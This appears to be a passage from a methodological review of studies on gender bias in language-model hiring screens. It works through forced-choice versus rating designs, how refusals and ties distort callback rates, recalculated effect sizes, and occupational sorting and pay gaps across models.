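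The volunteered preferences predicted the forced decisions in the dilemmas, so those decisions were not just noise. But a test that forces every answer mixes firm preferences with very weak ones. When both tests allowed neutral answers, the correlation between them fell close to zero or below it for many models, because too few choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. These tests did not involve job candidates, and "depends" would be an odd reply to a prompt that declares two candidates equal. A hiring study could still use the design by offering a tie first, then forcing a choice on the same adverts, to check whether the model's volunteered preferences match its forced ones.

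### How refusals distort the callback rate

A model can refuse to answer a forced-choice prompt. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi leave refusals out of the female callback rate. This makes little difference for five of their models, which refused to choose a candidate for at most 1.5 per cent of adverts, but Llama 3.1 refused for 5.88 per cent.

Leaving refusals out can be badly misleading unless the model refuses at random. Suppose a model would pick the woman for 50 nursing adverts and the man for 50 building adverts, but refuses 40 of the nursing ones. It then names 10 women and 50 men, so its female callback rate is 17 per cent instead of 50.

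Without knowing what the model would have answered, an analyst can still work out the extremes. Let *f* be the female callback rate and *a* the share of adverts the model refused. The woman was named for a share *f*(1 − *a*) of all adverts. If every refusal had gone to the man, that would also be her final share. If every refusal had gone to her, it would rise by *a*. Her share of all adverts therefore lies between

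*f*(1 − *a*) and *f*(1 − *a*) + *a*.

For Llama 3.1, *f* is 0.4102 and *a* is 0.0588, so the range is 38.6 to 44.5 per cent. The model would still favour men even if every refused advert had gone to the woman.

In one version of the experiment, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama 3.1 to answer as a person low in agreeableness, the personality trait of being considerate and cooperative. The model refused to choose a candidate for 63.95 per cent of the job adverts, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory. When it did choose, it picked the woman 11 per cent of the time.

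| Llama 3.1 | Woman named | Man named | Refused | Female callback rate | Possible range over all adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 38.6% | 55.5% | 5.9% | 41.0% | 38.6% to 44.5% |
| Low agreeableness | 4.0% | 32.1% | 64.0% | 11.0% | 4.0% to 67.9% |

With the persona, the callback rate for women dropped enough to make the model look far more biased against them. Refusals alone could explain the drop, because the range without the persona lies entirely inside the range with it. About 60 per cent of the additional refusals would then have to be on adverts for which the model had named the woman without the persona. Such adverts made up 41 per cent of its answers without the persona, so the refusals would have to fall disproportionately on them, but not extremely so. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi put every advert to the model both with and without the persona, so comparing the two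 answers to each advert would show how much of the drop comes from refusals and how much from changed choices.

The range shows what the result could have been if the model had named someone every time. If refusing is the right response to a request to choose by gender, there may be no hidden choice to recover. Reporting the women named, the men named and the abstentions as separate shares of all adverts, as the table does, is more informative. Castleman and colleagues report their results with abstentions in this form. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 98 per cent of the nursing pairs, so a callback rate calculated in the usual way would be based on the other 2 per cent.

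### The case for forcing an answer

An employer often cannot accept a tie. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi note that firms may have to sift through hundreds of résumés for a single position, and Castleman and colleagues that many real systems have to produce a definite ranking. If a shortlist has five places and the fifth and sixth candidates are equally good, one of them must be left out, and a test that allows ties would not show which one the model would leave out.

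Always breaking ties in favour of one gender can harm the other even though no single decision is wrong. Suppose a company fills 1,000 interview places, and 100 of them come down to a tie between a man and a woman. Tossing a coin for each tie would give women about 50 of those 100 places, and rarely fewer than 40, while always choosing the man would give them none. If the other 900 places are split evenly, women would get 450 places in total instead of about 500. A woman who ties in 20 separate applications would win about ten of them by coin toss, but none if the man is always chosen.

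Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. By that standard, always breaking ties in favour of women is also a fault, and a forced choice is a direct way to test for it.

How much the rule matters depends on how often ties occur. If *t* is the share of decisions that come down to a tie, *s* is the women's share of those ties, and the remaining decisions split evenly, women's overall share is

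½ + *t*(*s* − ½).

With *t* at 10 per cent and *s* at zero, this gives the 45 per cent in the example. With *t* at 1 per cent and *s* still at zero, women would get 49.5 per cent. A forced choice between equal candidates measures *s* but not *t*, because the researcher has made every case a tie. The more often real applicants differ in ways that matter for the job, the less a preference that produces a large gap in a forced choice will affect who gets interviewed.

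Forbidding ties also hides information an employer could use. An employer who sees that the model rated two candidates equally can interview both, ask a second person or look at something the résumés don't cover. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should prefer to abstain in high-stakes decisions, although they acknowledge that this creates more work for human reviewers. Abstaining also leaves the decision to a person, who may also break ties in favor of one gender.

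Telling a model to choose at random does not reliably produce an even split. When Marcuzzi and colleagues tried this on the DiscrimEvalGen questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 89 per cent under the ordinary prompt. Qwen3.6-35B chose the woman about 48 per cent of the time, but it had been nearly even before the instruction. An employer who wants ties broken fairly would do better to let the model declare them and use a random number generator to pick the candidate.

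## Choosing between two candidates and rating them one at a time

A model that has to choose between a man and a woman may pick the woman more often, yet give the two almost the same score when it rates them separately. Rozado found this when he ran both tests on the same résumés. Like Bai and colleagues, he argues that comparisons bring out more bias. Most other researchers who showed models one candidate at a time have also found small average differences, but in some jobs the differences favour men.

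### Women ahead in all 22 models

Rozado gave each of 22 models 700 job descriptions, ten for each of 70 professions, each with a pair of résumés. The model wrote a long explanation of which candidate was better qualified, and GPT-4o mini extracted the chosen name. Each pair was submitted again with the names swapped, which doubled the number of requests to 30,800. About 0.4 per cent of the replies were unusable, for example because the model refused to choose, which left 30,690 decisions.

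The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of these decisions. All 22 models favoured women, and women were chosen more often than men in each of the 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. The difference tended to be larger in professions where women make up more of the American workforce, with a correlation of 0.48. Neither larger models nor reasoning models were reliably more balanced than the rest. When a line stating the candidate's gender accompanied the name, the women's share rose to 58.9 per cent.

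Rozado drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each pair, except in reasoning models that don't accept the setting. The women's share tended to be lower at higher temperatures, as one would expect if randomness dilutes a preference, but the correlation (−0.37) was not statistically significant.

In the second test, the same models scored each résumé on its own from 1 to 10. Rozado's preprint reports averages of 8.65 under women's names and 8.61 under men's. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.09, which he calls negligible. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread.

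### Comparing the women's share with 50 per cent

To check that chance could not explain the forced-choice result, Rozado compared the women's share of 56.9 per cent with the men's 43.1 per cent, as if each came from its own sample of 30,690 decisions. But both shares come from the same decisions, and the men's share is simply what the women's leaves over. The comparison should be with the 50 per cent expected from a model with no preference:

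*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / √(0.25/*n*).

With *p* = 0.569 and *n* = 30,690, *z* is about 24, not the published 33.99. Either value would practically never occur by chance.

The correction matters more for the size of the effect. Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two proportions as

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

Rozado again compares women with men and gets an *h* of 0.28, which he describes as a small to medium effect. Measured against 50 per cent, *h* is 0.14, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

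With about 1,395 decisions per model, a preference for women is significant if their share exceeds about 51.9 per cent under the published test, or about 52.6 per cent under the corrected one. A model's result between the two figures could therefore lose its significance, but the overall finding doesn't depend on such cases.

The formula also treats the two answers about each pair of résumés as independent, which probably makes the test too conservative here. A clearly better résumé wins under both names, so the results vary less by chance than 30,690 separate coin tosses would.

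### Whether the scores predict the choices

If the models chose whichever candidate they would have scored higher, the score difference might explain the 56.9 per cent. Checking this requires knowing whether the published *d* uses the standard deviation of all the scores or that of the differences between each résumé's score under a woman's name and its score under a man's.

Rozado does not specify, but his test statistic suggests an answer. Each model scored 1,400 résumés under both a woman's and a man's name, which makes 30,800 pairs of scores across the 22 models. Dividing a paired *t*-statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives the average difference in units of the spread of the differences:

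16.14 / √30,800 = 0.092.

This matches the published 0.09, so *d* most likely uses the spread of the differences within pairs.

If those differences follow a normal distribution, the probability that a résumé scores higher under the woman's name is Φ(0.092), or 53.7 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A forced choice based on the scores would pick the woman at most that often, because the two candidates have different résumés and a difference in quality often outweighs a small bonus for gender. If *d* were based on the spread of all the scores instead, the prediction would be about 52.5 per cent.

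On these assumptions, the scores account for at most 3.7 of the 6.9 percentage points by which the women's share exceeds one half. Comparing the candidates directly added to the preference for women, but the results of the two tests differ less than "56.9 per cent" and "negligible" suggest.

The forced-choice test also included a job description, while the scoring prompt asked only about "overall suitability for a professional role". If a model favours women for particular jobs, scores given without a job description may not show all of that preference, even though the résumé reveals the profession.

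The scoring results are also inconsistent. Rozado reports that none of the 22 models showed a significant difference in scores when tested individually. But if each model contributed the same number of scores, 22 results that were not significant by his test could give a combined *t*-statistic of at most about 11, and he reports 16.14. The individual tests may have used different units, such as averages by profession, or one of the results may be wrong. Until someone checks the raw scores, the claim that no single model favoured women when rating candidates one at a time is less secure than the forced-choice result.

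### Promotions, loans and layoffs

The preference for women in forced choices extends beyond hiring, but it depends on whether being chosen is good for the person. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. Being chosen was a benefit in 12 of them, such as getting a promotion, a mortgage or a place at a university, and a harm in the other 12, such as being laid off, evicted or blamed for a failed project. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report.

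As in the résumé test, each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped. The table gives the results of both of Rozado's studies, with *h* as published and recalculated against 50 per cent:

| Decision | Gender cue | Women chosen | *h*, women against men | *h*, women against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Name | 56.9% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Hiring | Name and gender field | 58.9% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
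| Favourable outcomes | Name | 54.1% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Favourable outcomes | Name and gender field | 56.4% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Unfavourable outcomes | Name and gender field | 48.7% | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The significance tests in the January report do compare the women's share with 50 per cent, so only the effect sizes need correcting.

Women had a significant lead in ten of the 12 favourable situations. The exceptions were the two medical ones, emergency treatment and an organ transplant. The only significant difference among the unfavourable situations was that the models more often blamed the man for a couple's conflict.

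Women's share of the favourable outcomes was 6.4 points above one half, while their share of the unfavourable ones, such as layoffs and evictions, was only 1.3 points below it. A tendency to name women whatever the question therefore can't explain the hiring test, because it would have raised their share of the unfavourable outcomes above one half too. A general preference for treating women better doesn't fit neatly either, because it should have protected them from bad outcomes about as strongly as it helped them get good ones.

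A mixture of the two tendencies would fit. If naming women adds *n* points in every situation, and favouring them adds *f* points to good outcomes and takes *f* away from bad ones, then

*n* + *f* = 6.4 and *n* − *f* = −1.3.

This gives about 2.6 points for *n* and 3.9 for *f*. The estimate is rough because the favourable and unfavourable situations also differ in subject and in the documents the models read. A better test would use the same two employee evaluations and ask once whom to promote and once whom to lay off.

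### What models do with one candidate at a time

An, Huang and colleagues ran the largest of the isolated-rating studies, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned gender and race. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men scored lower. They estimate that the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points, and argue in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that such biases could affect hundreds of thousands of workers.

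Gao and colleagues tested 13 models for gender preference on 48,048 pairs of profiles for entry-level vacancies in the United States, asking for a yes or no instead of a score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, had a yes rate 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. Ten of the 12 later models had significantly higher yes rates for women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although only one model represents the older generation.

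They also report how many pairs received different answers, with a yes for one candidate and a no for the other. These counts make it possible to work out the women's share of the wins, as in a forced choice:

| Model | Women's lead in "yes" answers, in points | Pairs with different answers | Women's share of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.92 | 5.4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.11 | 7.1% | 49% |
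| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.03 | 7.8% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 13.7% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 2.3% | 54% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.68 | 7.7% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 3.8% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.63 | 5.6% | 56% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.67 | 5.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 4.0% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.12 | 10.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.85 | 4.3% | 71% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80 | 10.5% | 78% |

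The average of the last column is 55.8 per cent, close to the 56.9 per cent in Rozado's forced choice. The two studies used different models and résumés, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it shows that a lead of half a percentage point in separate decisions and a share of 55 to 57 per cent in a forced choice can reflect much the same behaviour. As with the field experiments, though, a model making forced choices would also have to pick someone from the many pairs in which both candidates got the same answer.

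The Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a clearer preference in isolated scores than Rozado did. Five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format for jobs in finance and health care. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, or 0.22 standard deviations of the differences within pairs. If those differences are normally distributed, the same résumé would score higher under the woman's name about 59 per cent of the time. The preference appeared for all four jobs and was slightly stronger for a secretary than for a nurse.

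GPT-4o had the strongest preference of the five, at 0.38. It was also among the 22 models Rozado tested, and a preference of that size would have been unmistakable with 1,400 pairs. The Japanese prompts specified the job, which supports the suspicion that leaving it out weakened his scoring test, but the language and résumé format also differed. Results for other models varied between studies too. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured women in the Japanese test but showed no gap in Gao and colleagues' test, while Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern. Isolated ratings are therefore no more stable than forced choices when the details of the test change.

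### An average near zero with opposite gaps beneath it

In November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University published an experiment in *PNAS*. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the applications and suggested salaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in screening scores was near zero. Women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

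In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and was not involved in the study, reports that the gap in scores was about 2.7 per cent in the most segregated occupations. Where women made up less than 10 per cent of the workforce, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Carrasco Farré adds that the opposite effects may explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other, and that auditors should check each occupation separately.

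The design can separate bias in how the models wrote the résumés from bias in how they judged them. This matters because the models wrote differently for men and women. Bot Mutiny reports that a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 per cent of the time after direct references to gender were removed. Elass (2024) planned the experiment well in advance, registering the design in May 2024 in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* with a target of 45,000 résumés.

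A smaller study of one model supports the same conclusion. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs typical of the Mexican labour market, in six occupational groups, and changed only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when presented as women's.

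These results partly agree with Rozado's. In his forced-choice test, women also did better in occupations with more women. But they were chosen more often than men even in male-dominated professions, whereas in the Bocconi and Mexican studies men had the advantage in some of those jobs.

### The same applications rated, shortlisted and ranked

Comparing separate studies can't isolate the effect of question format, because the studies also use different models, résumés and jobs. Vohra and Ravikiran kept those fixed and varied the format. They wrote 12 base profiles for each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and presented them under 40 full names, each suggesting a gender and one of four races. Five recent models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. The whole study took 40,726 requests.

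The models could rank applications as tied, and always did so when the applications differed only in the name. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their estimates on rankings in which the four applications also differed in quality, and they assigned the names so that no race got the better applications.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering women against men and three racial groups against White applicants, in every area and format. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their main question was about race. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal.

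For gender, their appendix reports how much better women did in ratings than in rankings, in standard deviations:

| Area | Women's lead in ratings minus lead in rankings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.03 | −0.14 to +0.20 |
| Lending | +0.01 | −0.16 to +0.18 |
| Triage | −0.01 | −0.18 to +0.16 |

These numbers would be negative if ranking candidates together had strengthened a preference for women, but they are all close to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran do not report women's lead in each format as a number, so the table shows whether the format changed the gap but not how large it was.

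The intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt. If a woman beat a man 56.9 per cent of the time in rankings of four people without ties, she would place 0.28 positions higher on average, or about 0.25 standard deviations. The interval for hiring allows women to gain at most 0.14 standard deviations more from being ranked than from being rated. This counts against comparison alone producing an effect as large as 0.25 standard deviations, but a smaller effect is still possible.

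Even so, this is weak evidence against Rozado's result. A slight preference for women changes the order less often when one application is clearly better than another. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately varied the quality of the applications, while Rozado's résumés were closely matched. Vohra and Ravikiran also left out the forced version, and they suggest that forcing an order may have caused part of the reversal in the charitable-aid study. Their models are newer too, and may favour women less than models from 2024 and early 2025.

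The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as the applicants' names did. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The data are too imprecise to establish that order has the larger effect.

### Why a comparison can enlarge a tiny difference

When two candidates are otherwise equal, even a small bonus for gender decides a forced choice. But even if a researcher scored each candidate separately and counted who scored higher in each pair, women could win a smaller share than in a direct comparison.

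Coarse scores hide small differences. The scores that Rozado collected average about 8.6 out of 10, so most of them must lie in a narrow band near the top of the scale. If a model very slightly prefers the woman but rounds its ratings to the nearest half point, it will often give both candidates 8.5, and the ratings won't show the preference. When the model has to choose one candidate, the same preference can decide the outcome. Rozado allowed decimals, which should reduce this problem, though a model may still favour round numbers.

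Scoring candidates separately adds noise, because a model may give slightly higher scores in one conversation than in another. This variation can put the man ahead even when the model slightly favors the woman. In a direct comparison, the model evaluates both candidates in the same conversation, so the variation affects both equally and cancels out.

The effect of this can be calculated. Let *w* be the bonus for a woman, *σ*ᵤ² the variance in leniency between conversations, and *σ*ₑ² the variance of everything else that affects a score at random. For two equally good candidates, the woman's chance of coming out ahead is

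Φ( *w* / √(2*σ*ᵤ² + 2*σ*ₑ²) ) when the model scores them separately, and

Φ( *w* / √(2*σ*ₑ²) ) when it compares them directly.

The isolated scores imply a 53.7 per cent chance for the woman. If differences in leniency make up half of the variance, a direct comparison raises her chance to about 55 per cent with the same bonus. To raise it to 56.9 per cent, those differences would have to make up about 72 per cent of the variance. The actual share would have to be higher, because the résumés in the forced choice also differed in quality. Differences in leniency, which cancel in a direct comparison, could therefore explain part of the gap between Rozado's two tests, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

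A comparison might also change the preference itself. When a man and a woman appear side by side, gender is an obvious difference between them, and a model may give it weight that it would not give to a name on a single résumé. The comparison would then create part of the preference it measures, whereas avoiding coarse scores and cancelling noise only make an existing preference easier to see.

An experiment could separate these explanations by also showing the model both candidates in one prompt and asking it to score each. If women's lead in points is the same as with separate prompts and only the noise is smaller, the comparison has made the measurement more precise. If the lead grows, seeing the candidates together has changed how the model judges them. Asking the model to choose one afterwards would show the additional effect of forcing a choice.

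### Joint and separate evaluation by people

Research on people does not support a general rule that comparisons reveal more gender bias, because comparing candidates can reduce it. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016), participants acted as employers and selected people for a mathematical or a verbal task, knowing each candidate's gender and earlier performance. Participants who saw one candidate at a time relied more on stereotypes about which gender is better at the task, while those who saw a man and a woman together relied more on the candidates' earlier performance.

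They argue that a single score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so evaluators fall back on what they believe about the candidate's group. A second candidate provides that comparison, which helps when the candidates' records differ in a way that matters for the job. In a forced choice between equally qualified candidates, the records give no reason to prefer either one, so comparing them gives the evaluator no better basis for choosing than gender. A model could therefore judge unequal candidates more fairly side by side than one at a time, and still show a gender preference whenever the candidates are equal.

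In *National Hiring Experiments Reveal 2:1 Faculty Preference for Women on STEM Tenure Track*, Williams and Ceci (2015) studied a case much closer to the forced choice. They surveyed 873 university faculty members in biology, engineering, economics and psychology in the United States. In the main experiments, each read descriptions of three finalists for an assistant professorship and ranked them. One man and one woman were equally strong, and the third finalist was slightly weaker. Roughly 67 per cent of faculty members ranked the woman first, about twice as many as ranked the man first. Only male economists showed no clear preference.

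That preference is stronger than the 56.9 per cent Rozado found in language models, so people as well as models can favour women among matched candidates. Williams and Ceci also found the preference without a direct comparison, in a smaller experiment where engineering faculty each rated one candidate and gave the woman higher ratings than an identical man.

In the main experiments, the finalists' descriptions summarized how highly the department already rated them, so faculty members had little reason to doubt that the woman was as good as the man. Real applications seldom include such a summary. An evaluator who would choose the woman when both candidates are known to be excellent might still underrate her when judging her publications or references without those ratings, and that would not show up in a choice between candidates described as equal.

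## Preference, stereotype or compliance: what a choice expresses

When a model answers "Ms. X", it may favour women in general, associate this job with women, or be predicting that this employer wants a woman. It may also have no basis for choosing, and name someone only because the prompt requires a name. "Favour" describes how the model tends to choose, and does not imply that it has feelings about the candidates.

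A single answer fits all four explanations. They differ in what they predict when the job, the wording of the advert or the instructions change:

| Explanation | Another job | Another wording of the advert | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring women | Still the woman | Still the woman | Still the woman, unless the prompt forbids it |
| Stereotype | Follows the job's association with men or women | Follows words with masculine or feminine associations | The same jobs remain the likeliest to go to women |
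| Predicting the employer's wishes | Follows what employers in that field usually want | Follows any request for a man or a woman | Follows the employer or person the prompt describes |
| Arbitrary answer | No pattern | No pattern | Changes with order or labels, and becomes a tie if the prompt allows one |

Several of these can operate at once. An extra term or two in the log-odds model of order effects makes room for all of them:

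log-odds of choosing the woman = *g* + *s* + *r* ± *b*

As before, *g* is the general lean towards women and *b* is the order effect. The new terms are *s*, the job's association with women, and *r*, the effect of what the employer seems to want. When *g*, *s* and *r* are all close to zero, order and chance decide the answer, and it is arbitrary. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did not fit such a model, but their remaining results are relevant to each term.

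### Which jobs go to women

To test for stereotypes, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi matched each Indian advert to the most similar occupation in an official American classification. They then calculated how often Llama 3.1 named the woman in each broad group of occupations:

| Occupational group | Female callback rate |
|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 31.2% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 31.3% |
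| Production | 35.7% |
| Community and social service | 46.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 47.7% |
| Personal care and service | 49.8% |

These differences fit the stereotype explanation well, and neither a general lean towards one gender nor a fixed order effect would produce them. But even in personal care, Llama 3.1 named the woman only half the time. It leaned towards men in the other five groups, and how strongly depended on the job.

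Other models, like those in Rozado's forced choices, combine a lean towards women with the same kind of sorting. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found both without a forced choice. They asked ten models to write story openings about people in 106 occupations, 75 per occupation, and inferred each main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men made up that share in only five.

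Yet the order of the occupations, from most male to most female, resembled human stereotypes. For Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in the callback study, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.69 with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement with the actual gender makeup of jobs in the American workforce was lower, at 0.61.

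Chen and colleagues suspect that training on human judgements raised the number of women in the stories. They cite GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such training and gave 82 per cent of its stories a male lead. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and weaker, so comparing one model before and after the training would be more convincing. The stories do show that a model can lean towards women even when it isn't choosing between two candidates, presented in some order, with ties forbidden, although inventing a female nurse differs from preferring one applicant to another.

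### How much sorting there is

The dissimilarity index measures this sorting. Suppose there were only two occupations, personal care and construction, with 100 adverts each, and Llama 3.1 named the woman for 50 of the care adverts and 31 of the construction adverts. Then 62 per cent of the 81 women and 42 per cent of the 119 men would be in care. The index would be the difference, 0.20, meaning that about 20 per cent of the women, or 16 of them, would have to move from care to construction for women and men to have the same distribution.

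The table shows each model's index across all occupations at callback parity, and the gap in advertised pay between jobs where the model recommends the woman and jobs where it recommends the man.

| Model | Index at parity | Pay gap, written answers | Pay gap at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.21 | −16.0 log points (−15%) | −9 log points (−9%) |
| Qwen | 0.21 | 0 | −14 log points (−13%) |
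| Llama 3.1 | 0.25 | −4.1 log points (−4%) | −9 log points (−9%) |
| Llama 3 | 0.32 | +13.8 log points (+15%) | +15 log points (+16%) |
| Ministral | 0.33 | +19.9 log points (+22%) | −84 log points (−57%) |
| Gemma | 0.38 | −22.7 log points (−20%) | −65 log points (−48%) |

A log point is one hundredth of a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of *x* log points corresponds to a percentage difference of

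100 × (*e*^(*x*/100) − 1).

Log points and percentages are nearly equal only for small gaps. A gap of −84 log points means that the women's jobs pay 57 per cent less, so if the men's jobs typically offered 300,000 rupees a year, the women's would offer about 130,000.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models recommend women for lower-paid jobs, but while five models do so at parity, only three do when the models' own answers are used. Llama 3 sorts strongly by gender without putting women in worse-paid work.

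### Why Ministral's pay gap changes sign

Ministral's written answers put women in jobs that pay 22 per cent more, but its probabilities at parity put them in jobs that pay 57 per cent less. When Mr. X was listed first, the model named the woman for only about 4,600 adverts, and about two-thirds of those had asked for a woman. The 22 per cent figure therefore mainly reflects what employers who ask for women pay. It also probably rests on fewer than 2,000 adverts, because only 36 per cent of all adverts state a salary.

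Callback parity adds more than 160,000 adverts to the women's side. Ministral would have named the man for nearly all of them, but gave the woman a slightly higher probability than it did elsewhere. The reversal therefore comes from comparing different sets of jobs. The figure at parity is better evidence of an association between well-paid work and men, while the written answers are closer to what an employer using that prompt would see, so neither figure alone describes how Ministral treats women.

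Pay itself may have little influence on the choice. The prompt contained only the job's title and description, so unless the description stated the salary, a model could respond only to things that correlate with pay, such as the occupation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's analysis of Llama 3.1's choices in a sample of 89,660 adverts supports this. The jobs for which it named the woman paid 3.0 log points less than those for which it named the man. They paid 3.4 log points more after adjustment for occupation and state, and the gap was practically zero after further adjustment for the month, education, experience and type of contract.

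All these analyses appear to list the candidates in only one order. The printed prompts, including those with personas, put Mr. X first, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi give results with Ms. X first only for the callback rates. This is a serious limitation for the written answers. With Ms. X first, Ministral named the man for fewer than 500 adverts, so its pay gap would compare those few with nearly the whole collection.

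The results at parity are less exposed to order effects. If the order effect were the same for every advert, it would shift all the log-odds equally and leave the ranking of the jobs unchanged, so a new threshold would give women the same half of the adverts as before. But order effects may well differ between occupations, in which case part of the apparent sorting could come from the order. Averaging each advert's log-odds over the two orders and recalculating the index and the pay gap would test this.

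### The wording of the advert

Occupations are broad categories, and the words in an advert show more precisely what a model responds to. The words accounted for about half of the variation in Llama 3.1's choice probabilities, which rules out a purely arbitrary answer for that model. Many of the associations are familiar stereotypes:

- Empathy, sincerity and mentoring went with women, and aggression, vigilance and supervision with men.
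- Microsoft Office and typing went with women, and web applications and big-data tools with men.
- Flexible hours and remote work went with women, and travel and night shifts with men.
- Neatness and a nice smile went with women, and requirements on height and weight with men.

The woman's probability of being chosen was 7.6 percentage points higher when the advert mentioned career counselling and 5.6 points higher when it mentioned writing. It was 1.6 to 4.5 points lower when the advert mentioned technical, financial or sales skills.

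Some patterns are harder to interpret. Cooking and hospitality skills were also associated with choosing the man. More frequent conjunctions, such as "and", raised the woman's probability of being chosen about as much as more frequent references to money lowered it. A model may therefore be responding partly to an advert's style or to the kind of employer that writes that way.

The paper's abstract describes a "strong alignment" with traditional gender stereotypes, but the match with human data was much weaker. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared each word's effect on Llama 3.1 with data from another Indian job portal. The effect had a correlation of 0.095 with how strongly employers link the word to requests for women, and 0.158 with the share of women among applicants. These correlations explain about 1 and 2.5 per cent of the variation. Estimates for thousands of single words are noisy,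 which lowers such correlations, and the match was better for words about flexibility and social skills. Still, a statistical model can predict half of Llama 3.1's variation from words without all of that half being stereotype in the usual sense.

These are also correlations between words and choices in existing adverts. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the language deliberately, writing 20 adverts in "agentic" language, with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 in "communal" language, with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how well each job suited a man or a woman with the same profile. In another test, the models played a male or female job seeker and rated their interest in the job.

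| Role of the model | Candidate | Agentic adverts | Communal adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Recruiter | Man | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Job seeker | Woman | 8.35 | 8.47 |
| Job seeker | Man | 8.46 | 8.22 |

In the recruiter role, men led by 0.13 points on agentic adverts and women by 0.42 on communal ones. A model that favoured women regardless of the job would have put women ahead on both. The job titles also differed between the two sets, but the pattern remained when the models were given only the descriptions, and neither gender's scores changed significantly when the models were given only the titles.

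Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the stereotype largely disappears when the model plays a job seeker, because the women's scores hardly change. Relative to the men's scores, however, the women's scores rose between agentic and communal adverts by 0.55 points in the recruiter role and by 0.36 in the job-seeker role. About two-thirds of the effect therefore remained, although the paper tests the changes for women and men separately, not the difference between them.

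### When the advert asks for a man or a woman

About 2 per cent of the Indian adverts state a preference for one gender, and there the models mostly did as the employer asked. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

where *A* is the share of adverts on which the model followed the request and *E* is the share expected if its choices were unrelated to the requests. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

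Llama 3.1 named the man for 87.0 per cent of the adverts that stated a preference for men and the woman for 90.2 per cent of those that stated a preference for women, so *A* is about 0.89. Since the two kinds of request are almost equally common, *E* is about 0.50, and kappa is 0.77. Kappa for the other models ranged from 0.55 for Granite, which followed about 78 per cent of the requests, to 0.92 for Ministral, which followed about 96 per cent.

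A job advert's stated request for a man or a woman affects the choice far more than the occupation does. Llama 3.1 chose the woman about 13 per cent of the time when the advert asked for a man and 90 per cent when it asked for a woman. It chose the woman 31 per cent of the time for construction jobs and 50 per cent for personal care jobs. In log-odds, the effect of the request was more than five times that of the difference in occupation.

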